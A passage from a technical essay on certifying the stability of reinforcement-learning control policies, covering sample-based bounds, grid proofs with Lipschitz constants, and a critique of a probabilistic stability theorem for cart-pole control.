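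Even so, reinforcement learning produced five policies whose certificates showed no violation in the sampled range. This is good evidence that policies can act well throughout a small domain that training covers thoroughly, such as the pendulum's.

### What a clean sample rules out

If the certificate's condition fails on a share p of the region's volume, the probability that N independent, uniformly random states all miss that share is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). This bound is about 5 percent when p = 3/N, so if none of the N states violates the condition, the violating share is below 3/N at 95 percent confidence.

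For a million samples, the bound is three millionths of the region's volume, whatever the number of state variables. But the same share of volume can be much wider in higher dimensions. In four dimensions, it could be a cube with sides 4.2 percent as long as the region's, which is 15 degrees of pole angle if the region covers a full turn.

A proof from samples also needs two numbers, a margin m by which every sample passes and a limit L on how fast the tested quantity changes with the state (a Lipschitz constant). Each passing sample then proves the condition at every state within a distance m/L of that sample. With m = 0.1 and L = 10, every state must be within 0.01 of a sample. Covering a region with sides of length 2 then takes a grid of 100 points along each axis, if distance means the largest difference in any one variable.

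| State variables | Largest hidden cube after a million clean samples, side as a share of the region's | Grid points needed for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17% | 10⁴ |
| 4 | 4.2% | 10⁸ |
| 6 | 12% | 10¹² |
| 12 | 35% | 10²⁴ |

In two dimensions, the grid needs only 10,000 points, the same number Long and colleagues sampled for the pendulum. Their test still isn't a proof, because they do not report m or L, and random points leave gaps. If 10,000 random points fall into 10,000 equal cells, about 37 percent of the cells stay empty. Hitting every cell would take about 98,000 points on average.

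A grid proof also has to leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where the margin shrinks to zero. Averaging over many steps can make a condition easier to satisfy but harder to prove. The condition for the pendulum includes V at a state 15 steps later. If each step can stretch the distance between two nearby states by a factor of 1.1, 15 steps can stretch it by a factor of 4.2. With a factor of 1.5 per step, the total is 438. L can grow accordingly. Branch and bound avoids a uniform grid by splitting only the boxes it can't decide, but it must also bound all the intermediate states. Long and colleagues report longer verification times for their multi-step conditions.

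The statistical bound requires independent samples that were not used to train V. If an engineer retrains V after each failure and tests it again on the same states, V may pass because it has been fitted to those states. Consecutive states of one trajectory don't meet the requirement either, because they are not independent.

### What a probability of stability refers to

*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guarantee based on recorded trajectories, without a model of the system. Because the system can be random, the paper defines stability to mean that the expected squared distance from the goal tends to zero from every starting state in some ball around the goal.

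Let c(x) be the squared distance from the goal, capped at c̄, and let L(x) now be a Lyapunov function that is never negative and never exceeds α₂c(x). The experimenters record M independent trajectories of T steps and average

L(x') − L(x) + α₃c(x)

over all the steps. If the average is at most −ε and T is large enough, the theorem gives a probability of stability of at least

1 − exp(−2M · [(ε − 2b₁T^(γ−1)) / b₂]²),

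where b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄ and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄. Here γ isn't the discount factor but a number between 0 and 1 that limits how slowly the distribution of states settles down.

The probability refers to the random draw of the M trajectories, since a given policy on a given system is either stable or not. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. A figure of 95 percent means that if the policy did not meet the theorem's condition for stability, at most 5 percent of batches of M trajectories would give an average as low as the one observed. It doesn't mean that 95 percent of states converge, or that the next run has a 95 percent chance of converging.

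The experimenters must also fix the policy and L before they record the batch. The paper's learning algorithm stops when its own training data passes the test, so a valid test would need new trajectories.

More basically, no batch can satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, so the theorem as stated never applies. The sum of L(x') − L(x) along a trajectory is the last value of L minus the first, because the terms in between cancel. The average therefore can't be lower than −α₂c̄/T, and it can reach −ε only if T is at most α₂c̄/ε. But the theorem also requires T to be at least (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)), which is larger, because b₁ exceeds α₂c̄ and the exponent exceeds 1. With the settings Han and colleagues list for their cart-pole task, T would have to be at least 150,000, and they used 250.

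A corrected theorem would still depend on coverage. Han and colleagues assume that training can start anywhere in the ball for which they claim stability. Their cart starts up to 1 meter from the center, but the other three state variables start within ±0.05, so the largest ball that meets this assumption has a radius of 0.05. Their simulations support the training method but not the guarantee. The algorithm stabilized the cart and pole from several starts, while ordinary REINFORCE left the cart away from the center and the pole oscillating.

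For a known deterministic system, combining a small certified region with simulation gives a simpler guarantee. A verifier first certifies a region around the equilibrium, and this region can lie entirely inside the visited set. The experimenters then simulate the policy from N random starts in a larger region. Apart from rounding errors, each trajectory that enters the certified region proves convergence from its start. If all N trajectories enter, the share of starts in the larger region that fail to converge is below 3/N at 95 percent confidence.

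This approach needs neither a V for the larger region nor a Lipschitz constant, and temporary rises in V do not matter. It does need enough trajectories to detect rare failures. If a policy fails from 1 percent of starts, 20 trajectories from random starts will all succeed 82 percent of the time, and it takes about 300 to reduce that chance to 5 percent. The failing starts may still cluster in a region that a real system can enter. A bound on the share of failing starts is possible even for a freely rotating pendulum under a continuous policy, where a full certificate is impossible because some starts always fail.
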